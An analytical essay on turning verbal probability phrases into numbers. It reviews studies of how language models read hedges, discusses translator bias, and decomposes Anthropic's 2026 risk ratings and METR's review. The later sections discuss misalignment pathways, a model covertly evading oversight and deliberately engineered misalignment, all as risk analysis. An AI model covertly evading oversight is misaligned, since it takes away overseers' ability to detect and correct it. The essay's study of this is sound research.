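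Most research on the words models write uses questions with known answers. In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) used the simplest approach with seven models. They collected all the answers in which a model used a given phrase and counted how many were right. If a model writes "fairly certain" in 50 answers and 35 of them are right, the phrase gets a value of 70%. These values worked fairly well for new questions from the same dataset, with an average error of about 8 percentage points, but the error rose to about 18 points on a different dataset.

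Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, extended this method to answers that contain several phrases. Their program gives each phrase a number between 0 and 1 and averages the numbers in each answer to get a score, *c*. It then adjusts the numbers to make the total penalty as small as possible, where the penalty for each answer is

−log(*c*) if the answer is right, and −log(1 − *c*) if it is wrong.

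A high score on a wrong answer therefore receives a large penalty. If every answer contained just one phrase, the best number for that phrase would be the share of answers containing it that were right, as in the simpler method. The program also moves the numbers for similar phrases closer together, which helps with rare phrases.

The researchers compared the fitted numbers with a table of 115 expressions that they had compiled from studies of people. In seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, the human table separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. The exception was GPT-4o on a set of school maths problems, where a right answer had only a 41% chance of scoring higher than a wrong one. Fitted numbers raised this to about 60%. So a table of what people mean by probability words doesn't always work for words written by a model.

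The more striking claims about individual words are much less convincing. For GPT-4o on a set of science questions, the fitted number for "very likely" was 0.355, compared with 0.853 in the human table, and the number for "likely" was 0. The fit used only 300 questions per dataset, and a phrase that appeared in only two answers, both wrong, would end up near 0. Eight phrases, including "because", "typically" and "very likely", got exactly 0.355, which suggests that there was too little data to tell them apart. For GPT-3.5 on medical exam questions, the fit gave an implausible 0.997 for "likely" and 0.008 for "highly likely".

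Treating a fitted number as a translation also has a more basic problem. The number measures how often a model is right when it uses a word, which depends on the model's calibration as well as its use of language. Suppose a weather forecaster says "likely" when she believes the chance of rain is 70%, but it rains on only 40% of those days. She means 70% and is overconfident. A fitted table would list her "likely" as 40%, which is useful for predicting rain but is not what she meant.

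Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, came closer to measuring what a model's words reflect. They asked 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each question several times and measured a model's confidence as the share of repeat answers that did not contradict its original answer. For each phrase, they averaged this confidence over all the sentences in which the model used it. This measure separates confidence from accuracy, because a model that is consistently wrong still counts as confident, but consistency is only a rough proxy for belief.

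The averages were again more stable within a dataset than between datasets. For GPT-5, the typical error was 11 points on new questions from the same dataset and 26 points on questions from a different one. The averages also differed surprisingly little from phrase to phrase. Within a dataset, the standard deviation across a model's phrases ranged from 8% to 29% of their average, depending on the model. If the average confidence was 80%, a standard deviation of 8% of that average would put most phrases within about six points of it, regardless of what a human reader took them to mean.

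Most models ranked their phrases fairly consistently across datasets, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A reader of a model-written review can therefore learn something from whether a sentence is hedged, but perhaps little from the choice between, say, "probably" and "likely".

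None of these fitted tables would help much with the Claude review in Anthropic's report. Fitting a number to accuracy requires many judgments that someone can mark right or wrong, and no such record exists for statements about catastrophic risk. Using the numbers from science or medical questions would mean applying them to a very different kind of task, which is where they performed worst.

### Risk ratings below 1%

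The experiments provide almost no evidence about what probability models would assign to "very low" in a risk report. Petridis and colleagues accepted only whole numbers from 0 to 100, and none of their 11 expressions contained "low" or "negligible". Tang and colleagues' English prompts allowed answers such as 0.001, but most of their sentences described ordinary events, and their phrases did not include "very low".

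Duan and colleagues' table of human ratings includes similar phrases. It has nothing between "impossible", at 0%, and "highly improbable", at about 5%. It puts "very low chance" at 14% and "non-negligible chance" at 60%, each based on only 27 ratings. A program that matched Anthropic's "very low but not negligible" to those last two phrases and averaged them, as the researchers do when an answer contains several phrases, would report a 37% chance of catastrophe. Someone could easily misuse the table this way, but the researchers built it to score answers to exam questions.

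As with surveys of people, a better test would let models answer in the form "1 in 10,000", and it would measure errors as ratios. A model that answers 1% when the author means 0.01% overstates the risk by a factor of 100, but its error of 0.99 percentage points is much smaller than the average round-trip error of the best model that Petridis and colleagues tested.

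## When the translator's own beliefs change the number

In a risk report, a probability word always comes with a claim, and translators often already have an opinion about that claim. Someone who thinks AI systems are likely to sabotage their developers may give "very low" a higher number than someone who finds the idea far-fetched, even if both understand the phrase in the same way. "Translator contamination" is a descriptive label for this effect, not an established term. Researchers who have measured something similar in language models call it a "knowledge bias".

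### Statements that the translator knows to be true or false

In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) describe asking ChatGPT in June 2024 to write headlines for two passages with the same structure. In both, scientists believed a claim to be "probable". ChatGPT's headline had scientists "conclude" that human activity is the main driver of climate change, but for the claim that early vaccination makes autism more likely, it had a study "suggest" a "possible" link. Asked directly, ChatGPT agreed with the climate claim and disagreed with the vaccine claim.

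The researchers first measured how people read probability words when they have no opinion about the claim. They showed 94 people sentences in which a named speaker believes something is "likely", "doubtful" and so on. They used 14 expressions, from "highly unlikely" to "almost certain", and 60 statements that no reader could check, for example that the speaker's boss owns a blue car. Participants gave the probability from the speaker's perspective, in steps of five percentage points.

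Ten models then answered the same questions. Seven matched the most common human answers significantly better than a typical person did, so most of the models were good at interpreting the words.

Belem and colleagues then switched to 60 trivia statements, half of them true and half false. One pair gave New York's nickname as the Big Apple or the Big Orange. A translator who attends only to the speaker should give "Tara believes it is likely" about the same number whether the statement is true or false. But the six models that agreed best with people gave numbers 7.0 points lower on average for false statements than for true ones. The difference was much smaller in a separate group of 89 people. They also tested whether four models knew the answers, and all four correctly judged at least 90% of the true statements and 83% of the false ones.

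An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss this effect because it pools true and false statements, so numbers that are too high for one half can cancel numbers that are too low for the other. GPT-4's average answers for each expression were 4.6 points from the human averages when nobody could check the statements and 3.8 points away for the trivia, so it appeared more accurate on the trivia. But when the researchers compared the true and false versions of each statement, they found a clear gap in GPT-4's answers.

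The gap also depended heavily on the word. It was 49.5 points for "possible", but about 5.7 points in most models for "uncertain". If the figure for "possible" is an average over the same six models, that one word contributes 49.5/14, or about 3.5 points, to the overall gap of 7.0. The other 13 expressions would then have an average gap of only

(14 × 7.0 − 49.5) / 13 ≈ 3.7 points.

The effect seems real, but its size varies too much for a translator to correct every word by 7 points. On a further 400 statements about school science, every model except the small Gemma 2B showed a significant gap, ranging from 5.9 to 17.3 points. When the researchers allowed for randomness in the trivia answers instead of taking each model's most probable one, the gap was about 11 or 12 points for GPT-4 and GPT-4o and 28 points for ChatGPT.

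The effect could be weaker or harder to see for AI risk than for trivia. The models could give New York's nickname with near certainty, but nobody knows the probability that an AI system will contribute to a catastrophe, so a model's belief about it may be weaker and have less influence. Rounding could also hide the effect, because the researchers asked for answers in multiples of five. If a model's reading of "highly unlikely" fell from 1% to 0.1% because it doubted the claim, the experiment would probably have recorded 0% both times.

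### Whether newer models still do this

Belem and colleagues ran their tests between April and June 2024, on models that are now very old. Later studies with a similar design leave out the comparison between true and false statements. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) tested Llama 4 Maverick on the same kind of sentence, but nobody could check whether the 20 statements it used were true. Petridis and colleagues, who tested models as recent as GPT-5.5, left out speakers and statements to isolate the meaning of the words. It is therefore unclear how large the effect is in current models.

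Research on a simpler task suggests that the gap may have shrunk. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) describes a study in which James Zou and colleagues asked 24 models 13,000 questions about facts and beliefs. When a sentence began "Mary believes that", a false belief reduced accuracy by 15.5% in older models but by only 1.6% in newer ones. However, GPT-4o is one of the newer models in that study, and it had a clear gap in the trivia experiment. A model may correctly report that Mary believes something false and still choose too low a number for how strongly she believes it.

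The same models did much worse when the user held the false belief. For sentences beginning "I believe that", newer models were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, and they tended to correct the user instead. This could matter for risk reports, which companies often write in the first person. If someone pastes in a passage that says "we believe the risk is very low", a model might treat it as the user's own opinion and argue with it. Changing "we believe" to "Anthropic believes" might help, but the new wording may not be neutral either. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, which tested 41 models with public weights, found that both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief to someone after "John thinks" than after a description of what John does.

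Only 34% of those 41 models responded to clues about what a character knew, and larger models responded more strongly. A LessWrong post, *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, reports a similar pattern for conversations in which people leave the room and miss new information. Current models kept track of who knew what much better than 2023 models did, but not as well as people.

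### How a prior belief changes the number

Bayes' rule shows how two translators can understand a word identically and still arrive at different numbers. Suppose the author's probability, *p*, is either 0.1%, 1%, 10% or 30%. The translator starts with a prior, meaning how plausible each value seems before reading the word, and multiplies it by the chance that the author would write "very low" when holding that value:

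P(*p* given "very low") = P(*p*) × P("very low" given *p*) / total,

where the total is the sum of these products over all four values. In this invented example, both translators agree about how the author uses the phrase. One considers the four values equally plausible, while the other worries about AI and expects a higher one.

| Author's probability | Chance of writing "very low" | Neutral translator, before | Neutral translator, after | Worried translator, before | Worried translator, after |
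|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 25% | 50% | 5% | 19% |
| 1% | 0.7 | 25% | 39% | 15% | 45% |
| 10% | 0.2 | 25% | 11% | 40% | 34% |
| 30% | 0.01 | 25% | 0.6% | 40% | 1.7% |
| **Average** | | **10.3%** | **1.7%** | **16.2%** | **4.4%** |

The worried translator's number is about 2.6 times as high, entirely because of the difference in priors. Someone who saw only 1.7% and 4.4% would probably conclude that the translators disagree about what "very low" means.

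The neutral translator thinks 0.1% is the most likely value, but their average is 17 times as high, mainly because they see an 11% chance that the author meant 10%. If both translators reported their most likely value instead of their average, the neutral one would write 0.1% and the worried one would write 1%. Two translators can therefore give different numbers because they summarise their uncertainty differently, as well as because they have different priors.

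*Assertion and Belief* (2026), which studies how language models interpret speakers, uses the same rule and points out a useful limit on the prior. If a speaker would never use certain words in a given situation, the chance in the second column is zero, and no prior can make that situation plausible again. A definition that authors follow strictly should therefore reduce contamination. Suppose the author had adopted a fixed scale on which "very low" always covers 0.1% and 1% but never 10% or 30%. The neutral translator's average would be 0.55% and the worried translator's would be

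(0.05 × 0.1% + 0.15 × 1%) / (0.05 + 0.15) ≈ 0.78%.

The worried translator's number would be only 1.4 times as high as the other's. The definition helps by leaving less room for the translators' opinions, since in this example both already agreed on how the author used the word.

Bayes' rule could also explain why "possible" had by far the largest gap in the trivia experiment. Someone might call an event "possible" at almost any probability, so the word reveals little about the speaker's view and the translator's prior has more influence. The base rate of an event also affects people's reading of "possible" more than their reading of low-probability terms such as "rarely". This doesn't prove that models calculate anything like Bayes' rule, because a model that simply mixed its own opinion into every vague sentence would produce much the same result.

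"Very low" could mean 1%, 0.1% or 0.001%, so the translator's prior can still greatly affect the number. This is true even though the phrase may look less vague than "possible" because it rules out the upper half of the scale.

### Error or sensible inference

Whether a translator should use prior beliefs depends on the question. The priors in the table concern what the author believes, and a translator can't avoid using some prior of this kind. If the translator and the author have seen much of the same evidence, the translator's own view is a reasonable clue to the author's. Tara is probably more confident about the Big Apple than about the Big Orange, so a small gap between true and false statements may be sensible. Translators go wrong when they substitute their opinion about the danger for an opinion about what the author believes. Someone who thinks the risk is 10% has no good reason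 to assume that a company's staff think so too, especially after reading that they call it "very low".

A reader who wants to estimate the risk itself, rather than what the company meant, starts with a prior about the true risk and considers how likely the company would be to write "very low" at each level. The company could be mistaken or have reasons to sound reassuring, so the phrase is weaker evidence about the risk than about the company's opinion. Suppose the chances of the company writing it are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 for true risks of 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 30%. The phrase then lowers the worried translator's average estimate of the risk from 16% to about 12%, although the same translator thinks the company meant about 4%.

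The 12% becomes a problem if someone attributes it to the company. If a regulator wants to know whether the company's own estimate exceeds a limit, 12% would make the company appear to have admitted something it never believed. The vaccine headline also misrepresented its source, because it made the scientists sound less confident than they were. Readers are better off with a sceptical account of a false claim, but the headline could have reported the scientists' view accurately and added that other evidence contradicts it.

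Contamination also causes double counting. Suppose an analyst thinks the risk is 10%, translates a company's rating as 4% partly for that reason, and then averages the two to get 7%. The analyst's opinion has influenced the result twice. If an uncontaminated translation were 1%, the average would be 5.5%. Using a language model for the translation doesn't remove the problem, because the model's own risk estimate then influences the average without the analyst's knowledge. If twenty analysts use the same model, their results may agree closely because the same estimate influenced them all.

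### Knowing what happened later

Translators often read a risk report months after it was written. Anyone who translates Anthropic's February 2026 ratings today may give a higher number because they know about the later hacking incidents and the higher August rating. Hindsight can also lower a number. A historian who knows that no attack on Yugoslavia came in 1951 might take "serious possibility" to mean a lower probability than Kent did.

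An obvious remedy is to tell a language model to ignore everything after a certain date. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026), a Bank of Russia working paper, tested whether this works for economic forecasts. In one example, the prompt told the model to use no knowledge of the world after May 2002 except three statistics, for interest rates, growth and inflation. One version gave the current date as May 2005, when the statistics were correct, and another gave the same statistics with the date February 2030. A model that obeyed the instruction should produce the same spread of forecasts for both dates, because it would have the same information.

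Kimi K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 all failed the test. Models can react to a date for other reasons, so a failure doesn't prove that they used later knowledge. Eliseev and Seleznev therefore moved the cutoff close to the models' release dates, so that the models had little or no later knowledge. With a few exceptions, the forecasts then depended much less on the date, which makes hindsight the more likely explanation for the failures.

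A model's stated reasons may not reveal hindsight either. In one sample answer, Kimi K2 forecast an American interest rate of 5% for May 2006, citing only what the Federal Reserve had done in the 1990s. The explanation showed no sign of later knowledge, but we can't tell from the answer alone whether the model used any.

Another remedy is to use a model whose training ended before the report came out. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that companies' published training cutoff dates are unreliable. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 gave the date of a mid-November meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi when the prompt said that the model's knowledge extended to November. The model may have guessed, since newspapers had already discussed a possible visit. A model's release date is a safer limit, as long as the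 company has not since updated the instructions it adds to every conversation.

Web search can also reveal later information, even with a date filter. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, and the results still featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. Later events had probably influenced how the search engine ranked old pages. A search for old articles about Claude might likewise favour those that predicted the 2026 incidents.

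These experiments concern forecasts and searches, so they don't show that hindsight changes how models translate probability words. But the results do mean that telling a model to ignore later events is not enough to rule out such an effect.

### Distrust, borrowed scales and nearby numbers

A translator who distrusts a company may assume that its staff privately believe the risk is higher than they admit. Similarly, people in the experiment on insomnia and deafness gave "possibly" a higher number when they thought a doctor was being tactful. There is recent evidence that the source of a statement also affects models' own beliefs, but it doesn't address how models interpret an author's words.

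In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models a short description and a hypothesis about it, followed by a new fact that made the hypothesis more or less likely. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but less so if there is a water-splashing festival nearby. The prompt introduced the fact with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". Across 15 set-ups, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, new facts moved the models' probabilities by an average of 16 to 29 points in the expected direction. In 13 of the 15, the movement was 2.0 to 8.9 points smaller when the fact came from "someone".

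The models gave hearsay less weight, but in several set-ups "someone said" also made them more likely to move their probabilities in the wrong direction, as if the unnamed speaker's word were evidence against the claim. If models treat a company they distrust the same way, they might raise their estimate of the risk in response to a reassuring sentence. Jhang had no standard for how far the probabilities should have moved, so the experiment can't show whether the models discounted hearsay too much or too little.

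The source of a claim may also matter. Jhang describes research by Schuster and colleagues, who found that models preferred claims from institutions to claims from individuals or social media, but reversed that preference when a less credible source's claim was repeated several times. A company's rating could therefore gain or lose influence depending on how often other sources in the model's input repeat or dispute it. This is an extrapolation, because the models in that research chose between conflicting documents.

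A translator might also contaminate the number by applying a fixed scale that the author never adopted, though this is conjecture. Someone who knows the IPCC scale might read "very low" as "very unlikely", recall a range of 0–10% and answer 5%. If many answers were exactly 5%, 10% or 20%, this would be a likely cause, although people also choose such numbers because they are round.

A translator might also copy a nearby number. Anthropic's February report contains many test scores and a survey question about a 50% probability, and any of these could influence a reader who has no other figure. Something similar may explain why people who read a forecast about half of a group of civilians gave "unlikely" a median of 50%. A language model could also repeat a number from its training data. Paleka and colleagues warn that models may copy public forecasts from prediction websites instead of making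 their own. A model asked to translate a company's rating could similarly reproduce a well-known estimate of extinction risk, even though that estimate concerns a different event.

Finally, a model might read its own maker's report differently from a rival's. Training could make a Claude model more trusting of Anthropic, or unusually critical of it in order to appear fair. A Claude model might also be better at interpreting how Anthropic's staff use words, which would make its translation more accurate. A difference between Claude's and GPT's translations would therefore not show which model was biased.

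### How to measure contamination

A test of translator contamination would change one part of a passage at a time and keep the probability word fixed. Take an invented sentence in which a company says that the chance of its model disabling its own monitoring this year is "very low". The researchers would ask each translator what probability the company had in mind, using versions such as these:

| Change to the passage | What a different number would suggest |
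|---|---|
| Neutral labels such as "the organisation" and "the event" replace the author and the topic | The translator's knowledge of the topic or the author affects the number |
| A rival's name replaces the company's name | Trust, distrust or a link to the model's maker affects the number |
| Another claim of similar severity replaces the original one | Beliefs about the claim affect the number |
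| A date far in the future replaces the real one | Hindsight may affect the number |
| Other test scores appear near the rating | The translator copies nearby numbers |

Masking the topic and the author gives a useful baseline, but not necessarily a more accurate translation. People may use "very low" for much smaller probabilities when they write about catastrophes than when they write about rain, and masking removes that clue. If the author meant 0.2%, a translator who sees only "the event" might answer 5%, while one who sees the full sentence and thinks the danger is absurd might answer 0.5%. The second answer is influenced by the translator's own beliefs but is much closer. Masking can also fail if a model recognises a distinctive phrase such as "very low but not negligible", so researchers should ask it afterwards to guess the author and the topic.

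Swapping the claim has a similar weakness, because the author probably knows that some events are more common than others. A translator who gives "very low" a higher number for a dam collapse than for an asteroid strike may be making a sensible guess about what the author believed. A cleaner test would give translators information that the author could not have had. One group might read only a company's statement that the risk of a dam collapse is "very low", while another also learns that inspectors found a crack a month after the statement. The crack is a good reason to raise one's estimate of the danger, but it can't change what the company meant. If the second group gives a higher number for the company's meaning, the translators' own beliefs about the danger have contaminated their translation.

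Researchers should also ask each translator for a personal estimate of the risk, in a separate conversation if the translator is a model. They could then fit a line to the answers:

log(translated number) = *a* + *b* × log(translator's own estimate).

A slope *b* of 0 means that the translations don't vary with the translators' beliefs, and a slope of 1 means that they rise in proportion to them. For example, if translators who put the risk at 0.1% and 10% read the same phrase as 0.5% and 2%, the slope is log(4)/log(100), or about 0.3. Logarithms suit this purpose because they make a change from 0.01% to 0.1% as large as one from 1% to 10%. A slope across different people could also arise because some give high numbers for everything. It is better evidence that beliefs affect translations if one translator's answers change when only the claim or the later information changes.

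The test needs several translators, including models from different companies and people with different views about AI. Running one model ten times would show how consistent it is, but every run would reflect the same beliefs. If the model's maker wrote the report, models from other companies should translate it too. Researchers should publish every translator's answers as well as the average, since the spread is part of the result.

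Each translator should give a lowest, a best and a highest value, preferably in the form "1 in how many?". The way researchers ask can change the result. When Jhang asked models for five weighted estimates instead of a single number, the models gave fewer extreme answers in all 15 set-ups. But in some set-ups their answers also responded less to new facts, by up to 13.7 points. A method that makes models less responsive in general could make contamination look smaller than it is, so researchers should use the same method for every version of a passage.

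None of these comparisons can show which number the author had in mind. To learn that, researchers have to ask the authors separately, before any of them see the translations. The best time to ask is when the authors are choosing the word, because later events may change their memories too. An Anthropic employee asked today what "very low" meant in February also knows about the incidents that followed. If several authors wrote down different numbers at the time, the right benchmark is their whole range, and any translation within it would be hard to call wrong.

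## Two published risk ratings translated step by step

Anthropic has published enough of the reasoning behind two of its risk ratings that readers can translate the individual steps into probabilities, as well as the final ratings. The "very low" rating for automated research in February 2026 relied mainly on a staff survey. The August 2026 rating for misalignment came from a chain of claims, most of them worded as likelihoods. In both cases, the wording is consistent with a very wide range of probabilities.

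### A survey whose lowest answer was "<50%"

Claude Opus 4.6 scored so well on Anthropic's research tests that the company couldn't use them to rule out that the model matched an entry-level researcher. Anthropic therefore asked 16 technical staff whether the model could soon replace one. It reasoned that a model that couldn't do so was far from automating a whole field. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi responded "Yikes" to this reliance on employees' opinions.

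Anthropic showed the questions to METR, which reviewed this part of the report. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1 in 10,000 and someone who put it at 49% would both have had to choose it. If all 16 people chose it, their average estimate could be anything from 0% to just under 50%.

The real answers were less clear than that. Five of the 16 first chose something higher. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or that they took a dimmer view of the model on reflection. But one of the five never gave a direct answer to the original question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and its report stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. With one answer missing, the highest possible average is

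(15 × 50% + 100%) / 16 ≈ 53%.

The staff probably thought the chance was much lower than this, but their answers don't rule it out.

METR considered the follow-up a minor problem. It noted that employees might feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation than in a survey, though it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. Even without any pressure, contacting only the people with high answers could lower the result but not raise it. If two of the other 11 had misread the question as being about a harder threshold, nobody would have found out.

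METR also thought the wording might have influenced the answers. Staff read at the start of the survey that it was a main input for "ruling out or in" a stricter tier of safeguards, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". More seriously, METR doubted whether staff could judge such things accurately at all, because of its own randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity.

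METR recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people write any percentage. This would have helped a lot. If all 16 had chosen the new option, their average would have been below 1%. If 15 had chosen it and one had chosen the next option, covering 1% to 50%, the average could have been as high as

(15 × 1% + 50%) / 16 ≈ 4%.

Both labels conflict with the fixed scales. Anthropic's survey used "unlikely" for anything below 50%, while the American intelligence scale uses it for 20–45%. METR's "very unlikely" covers 0–1%, entirely outside the American range of 5–20%. METR described its option as "closer to representing 'very low'", which suggests how it reads Anthropic's rating. But the option is for a three-month forecast of what a model can do, and METR might use "very low" for much smaller probabilities when the event is a catastrophe.

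### From a junior researcher's job to a catastrophe

Even a precise survey result would not be a probability of catastrophe. Let *c* be the chance that the model can fully automate research, *r* the chance of a catastrophe if it can, and *s* the chance of a catastrophe from AI-driven research if it can't. Then

P(catastrophe) = *c* × *r* + (1 − *c*) × *s*.

The survey gives an upper limit for *c*, because automating a whole field is harder than doing one junior researcher's job. Values of 0.1% and 49% both fit the survey. If *r* is 1% and *s* is zero, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 when *c* is 0.1% and about 1 in 200, or 490 times as high, when *c* is 49%.

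METR's main objection to the argument is in effect that *s* may not be zero. Progress might become dangerously fast if AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results, even if people still chose the direction of research. If *s* is 0.1%, the total stays at about 0.1% even when *c* is almost zero, and we could not lower it further with any survey about replacing researchers.

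Anthropic's own definition of the danger seems to support METR here. Its recommendations for the industry describe AI that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams, and the survey question about replacing a junior researcher mostly covers automation. The survey also provided some evidence about acceleration. According to Anthropic, staff estimated that the model had raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Doubling one person's output doesn't necessarily double the pace of research, and METR would distrust these estimates too, but they are a reason not to assume that *s* is zero.

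Anthropic also used AI research as an "early proxy" for other fields, assuming that AI would automate AI research before other fields that could cause a catastrophe. METR thought the assumption was probably correct but wanted an explicit argument for it.

### METR's verdict and Anthropic's response

METR judged the report's evidence inadequate and wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating on that evidence alone. It still agreed with the rating because of evidence from outside the report. METR's own tests suggested that the model couldn't automate research in key fields, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model doing so.

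This explains an odd pattern in METR's verdicts on individual claims. METR agreed that the model was not close to automating research, but was "uncertain" whether this was enough to call the risk "low". It then agreed that the risk was "very low". METR had specifically questioned Anthropic's reasoning, but a translator who sees only the final agreement could easily conclude that METR confirmed that this reasoning leads to a small number.

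Anthropic responded to METR's questions with unpublished material, including an analysis of how staff used the model and examples of its mistakes. METR considered this meaningful evidence that the risk was lower, but it was not enough without the outside evidence.

METR also wrote two versions of its review. The original (METR, 2026) lists the miscounted survey answer as a significant issue. The updated version drops this criticism because METR expected Anthropic to correct the count and to specify that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the model's tools. Neither change would narrow the range of probabilities consistent with the answers. Anthropic could veto publication of the review, but METR reports that there were no redactions.

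By August, Anthropic was relying on different evidence. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs of* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's products. Anthropic also believed AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. This evidence addresses METR's point about acceleration much more directly than the February survey did.

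Anthropic had also built a test from problems its staff had solved. According to thezvi, its best internal model found the cause of 62.8% of them, and the company thought a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. These figures are easier to check than opinions, but they are test scores, and a translator would still need values for *r* and *s*.

### The chain of claims behind the August rating

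For misalignment, Anthropic used a more formal argument. It defined the risk as expected harm and divided it into three parts: harm through eight listed pathways from misalignment that arises unintentionally, harm through any other pathway, and harm from misalignment that someone deliberately engineers. It then divided the first part by type of misalignment. Misalignment is "known" if the company has reason to think it exists. Unknown misalignment is "pervasive" if it appears across a broad range of inputs and "context-dependent" if it appears only under narrow conditions.

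For each type, thezvi's account gives the following formula:

expected unmitigated harm = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm not mitigated.

Anthropic judged these factors in words, and sometimes gave one judgment for two factors together.

| Type of misalignment | Probability that it occurs | Expected harm | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | already observed | "low" | "likely" |
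| Unknown, severe and pervasive | "very unlikely" | no rating | "somewhat likely" |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | included in the expected harm | "low", with less confidence | "likely" |

### Multiplying translated words

The branch for pervasive misalignment is the easiest to translate because it has separate verbal ratings for occurrence and mitigation. It has no rating for harm, so the calculation below holds harm fixed. The results are percentages of the harm that such misalignment would cause if it existed and nobody mitigated it, not probabilities of catastrophe.

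Suppose that "very unlikely" means 1–10%, and that "somewhat likely to be mitigated" means that 55–70% of the harm is prevented, leaving 30–45%. The lowest and highest results are

1% × 30% = 0.3% and 10% × 45% = 4.5%.

The tenfold range for occurrence and the 1.5-fold range for mitigation multiply, so the highest result is 15 times the lowest, even though neither range is unreasonable for its phrase. Other meanings of "very unlikely" give very different results, even with the same range for mitigation.

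| Meaning of "very unlikely" | Range | Result for the branch |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration above | 1–10% | 0.3–4.5% |
| American intelligence scale | 5–20% | 1.5–9% |
| METR's proposed survey option | under 1% | under 0.45% |

The American scale gives a narrower relative range (sixfold), but it excludes every value below 1.5%. Its results don't overlap with those from METR's option. The choice of scale can therefore matter more than the uncertainty within any one scale. Anthropic didn't adopt either scale.

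The word "mitigated" adds another ambiguity. The formula needs a share of the harm, but "somewhat likely to be mitigated" sounds like a probability. If there is a 60% chance of preventing all the harm, 40% of it remains on average. If there is a 60% chance of preventing only half of it, the remaining share is

0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 100% = 70%.

That is well above the 45% used as the upper limit.

The missing rating for harm probably matters most. If unmitigated severe pervasive misalignment had between a 0.1% and a 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe, the fifteenfold range would become a 1,500-fold range. Based on the first row of the table, the chance of catastrophe through this branch would then be between about 1 in 330,000 and 1 in 220.

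The ends of such a range are unlikely if the errors in the factors are independent, because every factor would have to be at its lowest or highest value at once. If three independent factors each have a tenfold range, with all values equally likely on a logarithmic scale, their product has a thousandfold range, but the middle 90% of results cover only about a 46-fold range. Errors in translated words may not be independent, though, because a translator who gives one phrase too high a number could easily do the same with the next.

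### Claims that depend on one another

Anthropic's argument begins with the claim that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning that they probably can't deliberately evade the company's oversight. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. The estimates for the chance of pervasive misalignment and the share of harm left unmitigated could therefore both be too low for the same reason, and multiplying their separate averages would then give the wrong answer.

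Here is an example with invented figures. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the claim about covert capabilities is true. If it is, pervasive misalignment has a 1% chance of occurring and 35% of the harm would be left unmitigated. If it is false, the figures are 20% and 90%. The average chance of occurrence is 2.9% and the average unmitigated share is 40.5%, so both fall within the ranges used above for Anthropic's words. Multiplying them gives about 1.2%. But the correct calculation keeps the two cases separate:

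0.9 × 1% × 35% + 0.1 × 20% × 90% ≈ 2.1%.

The true figure is almost twice as high, and about 85% of it comes from the unlikely case in which the claim is false. A translator could not learn this from the phrases "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely".

Judging mitigation on the assumption that the misalignment has occurred avoids this error. In this example, 73% of the harm would then remain, so mitigation would be somewhat *unlikely*. Anthropic's staff may well have judged it on that assumption, in which case multiplying the factors is fine. thezvi objects that "somewhat likely" would then be too optimistic, because people are unlikely to have mitigated pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected. I find no number in that objection, but a translator who accepts it would need a higher unmitigated share than 30–45%.

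### When "low" is an amount of harm

In the other two branches, Anthropic rates the expected harm as "low". Because expected harm combines a probability with the size of the harm, a translator can't replace "low" with a percentage.

A translator can also easily count a probability twice. The expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment already includes the probability of that misalignment. Multiplying it by a separate 5% chance that the misalignment occurs would make the result 20 times too low.

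The next step is to add the parts of the total, which can also change the rating. Anthropic thought its arguments supported "very low" for the eight pathways, but it rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". thezvi points out that this makes the total at least "low". Suppose "very low" means less than 1 unit of expected harm and "low" means 1 to 10 units. Engineered misalignment then contributes at least 1 unit, so the total can't be "very low". Anthropic's view that "very low" might still be justified makes sense only if the two terms overlap or if Anthropic meant the eight pathways alone.

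Several "low" risks can also add up to a total that is not low. Anthropic considers both the risk from engineered misalignment and the risk from pathways outside its list low. If each were 6 units, together they would be 12, which is above the range for "low" in this example.

### How small risks accumulate

Anthropic's August rating covers only the models that existed at the time, including internal ones. With a new report every three to six months, the company could rate the risk "very low" dozens of times over a decade. The table shows how a constant risk would accumulate if each rating covered four months and the periods were independent. Ten years contain 30 such periods, so the total risk is 1 − (1 − *p*)³⁰, where *p* is the risk in each period.

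| Risk per four months | Over one year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.3% |

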